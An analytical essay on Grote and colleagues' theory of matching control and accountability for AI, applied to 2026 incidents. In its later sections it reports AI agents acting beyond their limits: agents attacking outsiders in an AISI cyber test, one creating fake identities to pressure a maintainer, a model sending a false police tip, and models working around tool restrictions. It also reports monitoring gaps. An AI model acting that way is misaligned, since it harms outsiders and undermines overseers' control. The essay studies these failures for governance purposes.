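Matthias thought that learning machines leave a responsibility gap. Grote and colleagues concentrate instead on what people can arrange before anything goes wrong.

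### Why control and accountability should match

The theory that Grote and colleagues published in the *Academy of Management Review* in 2026 starts from the premise that control and accountability each contribute to safety. Control enables people to prevent harm, and accountability motivates them to use that control for the benefit of others as well as themselves, because they may have to justify what they did.

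Neither accountability nor control works well alone. In a review cited by Grote and colleagues, Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability reduces a bias in people's decisions only if they understand the bias. Grote and colleagues also cite Hall and colleagues, who found that accountability caused less stress to employees who had more control over their own work.

Accountability and control don't always go together. A driver may be held accountable for a crash she had every reason to avoid but could not have prevented. A manager who cuts the budget for testing her van has control over its safety, but if he never has to explain the cut, he may prefer to save money.

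One mismatch can also cause the other. If the manager cuts the tests and then writes a contract that makes the driver accountable for every crash, he moves accountability from someone with control to someone without it.

This argument is about preventing harm, so it does not depend on whether the driver deserves blame. Even if punishing her is fair, it will not shorten the van's stopping distance.

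### From users to developers to senior management

Grote and colleagues then ask who should be accountable as systems become more adaptive, meaning more able to act and change without human direction. They distinguish three levels:

| Adaptivity | Example | Who controls the outcomes | Who answers for the outcomes | Who answers for how the system works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A programmed system or a small trained model | Users | Users | Developers |
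| Medium | A large trained model that no longer changes | Developers in part, and users in part at best | Developers | Developers |
| High | A deep neural network that keeps learning during use | Developers in part | Developers | Developers, or their senior management if the developers cannot have enough control |

Users of a simple system should answer for its outcomes only if they can understand it and make the final decision. Suppose a bank clerk uses a program that scores loan applications on five factors. To have control, she needs to see the factors and be able to overrule the score. Her employer must also give her time to think and not punish her for disagreeing with the program.

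Users may not understand a more complex model's output well enough to answer for it. Developers can compensate by freezing the model or choosing a simpler method. In a study described by Grote and colleagues, teams that built conversational software for Amazon's Alexa mostly used scripted rules instead of large language models, which made it easier to keep conversations socially acceptable.

Developers have only partial control over a system that keeps learning during use. They can still test it, monitor it and limit the conditions in which it operates, and being accountable gives them a reason to do so. Users can help by reporting what they see in their daily work.

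Accountability passes from developers to their senior managers if the managers push them to the limit of their abilities without adequate safeguards for testing and monitoring. Grote and colleagues give the example of a safety researcher who left OpenAI days after it launched its GPT-4o model in 2024. They expect accountable managers to set up better processes for reducing risk and to build closer ties to independent oversight bodies. Senior managers also have duties at the lower levels, such as giving users and developers the authority they need.

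Senior managers rarely understand a neural network better than its engineers do. If control means understanding, predicting and influencing the system, managers have less of it than anyone else in the firm who works on the system. They do have managerial control over budgets, deadlines and the decision to release. Grote and colleagues leave this kind of control out of their definition, but their case for holding management accountable depends on it. Their case is still a good one, because managers control the choice to release a system that nobody understands.

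The rule also gives managers a reason to insist that the developers could have controlled the system, because managers answer for its functioning only when the developers could not have. A firm can make this harder by recording before the release what each group can control and who will answer for anything neither group can control.

The table also underestimates how much control some users have, because it judges this largely by whether they can understand the system. The Danish case workers could not follow the reasoning of the model that looked for signatures, but they had good control over the outcome because they could check it easily and had time to do so.

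### Negotiating who controls what

No single party knows enough to divide control and accountability well, so Grote and colleagues want the parties to divide them together. Under centralised governance, one firm's senior managers set the rules and deal with each of the other parties separately. Under decentralised governance, all the parties agree on the rules and hold one another to them. Grote and colleagues think decentralised governance suits AI because the work is complex and keeps changing.

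The parties have to negotiate. In a distributive negotiation, each party assumes that whatever it gains the others lose, so it tries to get as much control and as little accountability as possible. In an integrative negotiation, the parties look for arrangements that benefit everyone.

The designer of the van that learned to brake late and the delivery company that runs it might both gain by sharing what they know. The designer knows that pressing the accelerator trains the van, and the company knows that its drivers press it because they are late. Neither can foresee the crash from its own knowledge alone. If they share what they know, the designer can agree to freeze the software between tested updates, and the company can agree to relax its timetable. Both should then face fewer claims for damages.

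Grote and colleagues describe similar negotiations in real projects. At one company, data scientists building a hiring tool needed managers' and employees' performance assessments, which caused tension. The human resources team explained the legal and ethical limits to the data scientists and introduced a new company-wide standard for assessments. In another project, researchers and a public health agency developed a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool. After long consultation, they chose a model that everyone could understand over a slightly more accurate but far more complex one.

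According to the theory, such cooperation is more likely when the parties share information extensively and try to see the system from one another's point of view. It is also more likely when they all treat accountability for reducing risk as a shared norm, which makes powerful firms more willing to listen. Grote and colleagues want these negotiations to continue for as long as the system is in use, because experience may show that the original division no longer works.

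### Objections to the theory

Grote and colleagues illustrate the theory's six propositions with real cases, but they have not tested any of them and call on other researchers to do so. A fair test would have to measure control and accountability before any accident. Otherwise a researcher who already knows that something went wrong can almost always find someone who had control without accountability, and the theory will seem to explain every failure.

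Powerful firms may also have little reason to negotiate as equals. Grote and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Uber's refusal to disclose the algorithms that match drivers with customers and rate the drivers' work. They hope such firms will accept a shared norm, partly to protect their reputations. But concern for its reputation will influence a firm only if outsiders can find out what it did, so the theory probably depends more on courts, regulators and journalists than its emphasis on negotiation suggests.

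Another problem is that the people most at risk may not take part. Grote and colleagues concentrate on developers, users and their managers. They consider people such as rejected job applicants only indirectly, assuming that a good division of control and accountability will benefit them too, though that assumption can be wrong.

Suppose the designer and the delivery company are considering a lower speed for the van. It would cost them $300,000 a year in slower deliveries and prevent $500,000 of injuries to pedestrians. If courts make the firms pay for only 40 per cent of such injuries, the lower speed saves them $200,000 in compensation, so together they are $100,000 better off keeping the higher speed. Even if they share everything they know and understand each other perfectly, they can still leave pedestrians with $300,000 of preventable, uncompensated injuries.

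Shared accountability may also become diluted. If five organisations make a decision together, each can explain its own part and blame the other four. Grote and colleagues want responsibility to be shared and not diffused, but agreement among the parties does not guarantee this. One remedy is to name a single party that must answer to injured people first and can then recover its costs from the others. British insurers have this role after a crash involving a self-driving car.

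### The AI Security Institute's test

Two incidents from 2026 show how control over a system can be separated from accountability for it. Both involved AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of 122 runs, an agent also acted against real people or organisations.

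| Model | Runs | Runs in which an agent acted against outsiders | Number of such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

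AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. It describes both choices as common practice in such tests. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means.

These conditions do not explain everything, since agents also acted against outsiders in some runs with correct instructions. Mythos 5 did so in about one run in five. Five other models never did, although less capable models may have been less able to try. AISI therefore controlled what the agents could reach, and Anthropic had at least partial control, through training, over how its model behaved.

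The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. But the team relied on general security monitoring, because nobody had built a system to watch the agents as they worked.

In its account, published on 4 August, AISI acknowledged that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". AISI notified GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and worked with it to inform the people the agents had contacted.

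Anthropic first said that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to test AI agents safely, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The company was more specific on 31 August, when its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this and several related incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

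Anthropic adds that it had described both faults in earlier system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. AISI could therefore have expected some trouble, and Anthropic knew of faults that could matter more once the filters were off.

The two organisations later published separate investigations on the same day. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test for AISI in a simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore give its supervisors less understanding, and so less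 control, than they expect.

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. It is also introducing checks that each task is solvable and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. In a follow-up, AISI (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. This requirement is close to Grote's premise of partial non-controllability, but AISI adopted it for these tests only after the agents had acted against outsiders.

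### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic had set the conditions in the second incident. On 18 July, in one of its automated tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 received instructions to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and included a police tip form. The model submitted the form with a false claim that it might have information about the case.

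A list of banned actions protects outsiders only from the dangers its author has thought of. Claude's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to an Anthropic passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

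Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent it. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Two days later, Anthropic disclosed the incident along with several others. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal and that it notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names, partly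 at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, according to Fortune. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

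### What the theory explains and what it misses

The theory explains why AISI needed to keep reviewing its decisions. Open internet access may have been reasonable with earlier models, but it gave more capable agents a way to reach outsiders. Renegotiating the conditions for each new model, as Grote and colleagues recommend, would have given AISI and the developers a chance to notice this.

Developers and users need each other's information. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic reports that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The partner was in the best position to check the connection, while Anthropic could search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts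 and found no other cases as serious.

The theory's three levels fit these incidents less well. Language models like Mythos 5 normally do not change while people use them, so by the theory's examples they have medium adaptivity. Yet an agent can find new ways to pursue a task even if its underlying model stays the same. In AISI's test, one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the earlier run affected later ones without any retraining.

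Under the table, developers would also be accountable for such a model's outcomes. In AISI's test, however, AISI was the user, and it set the most important limit by deciding what the agents could reach. The theory's general principle, that accountability should match control, fits this case better than the table does. AISI should answer for the open connection and the missing monitoring, and Anthropic should answer for the behaviour it trained into the model and the faults it already knew about.

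Control and accountability matched fairly well in Philadelphia, because Anthropic had built the model, designed the test and reported the result, but the police still waited 81 days. Being able to stop a test at any moment does not help an organisation that has not noticed anything wrong.

The theory covers outsiders least, although they mattered most in both cases. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The software maintainer prevented harm without agreeing to take part in a test or knowing there was one. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the software's users might well have blamed the maintainer first, creating a new kind of moral crumple zone.

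### What the European Commission can do

AISI and Anthropic first investigated themselves and chose what to publish. Both then planned independent reviews by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR can ask questions and publish its judgement, but it cannot fine anyone or order a company to change its tests.

The European Commission can impose heavier penalties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also request information about their models and restrict their access to the European market.

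It is less clear whether the law covers tests like these. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that it meant to run a simulation and that an accidental internet connection does not turn it into a real-world test. The Commission could reply that the agents affected real computers, whatever the company intended.

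An exemption for tests is reasonable because developers cannot find dangerous behaviour without trying to provoke it, and they might test less if every test exposed them to a fine. But people outside the test have not accepted its risks, and it makes no difference to them whether the model is already on sale. It would make sense to exempt tests that cannot reach outsiders and to hold developers accountable for keeping tests isolated. Developers should also be accountable for isolating tests built by a partner, since they choose the partner and supply a model without its usual safeguards.

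The exemption is also a poor fit for models that are already available. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for about nine months when it sent the false tip.

Even a successful investigation by the Commission would cover only some of the parties that had control. Its powers apply to the companies that provide the models, not to AISI, which set the conditions of its own test. AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and would have to answer to ministers and Parliament.
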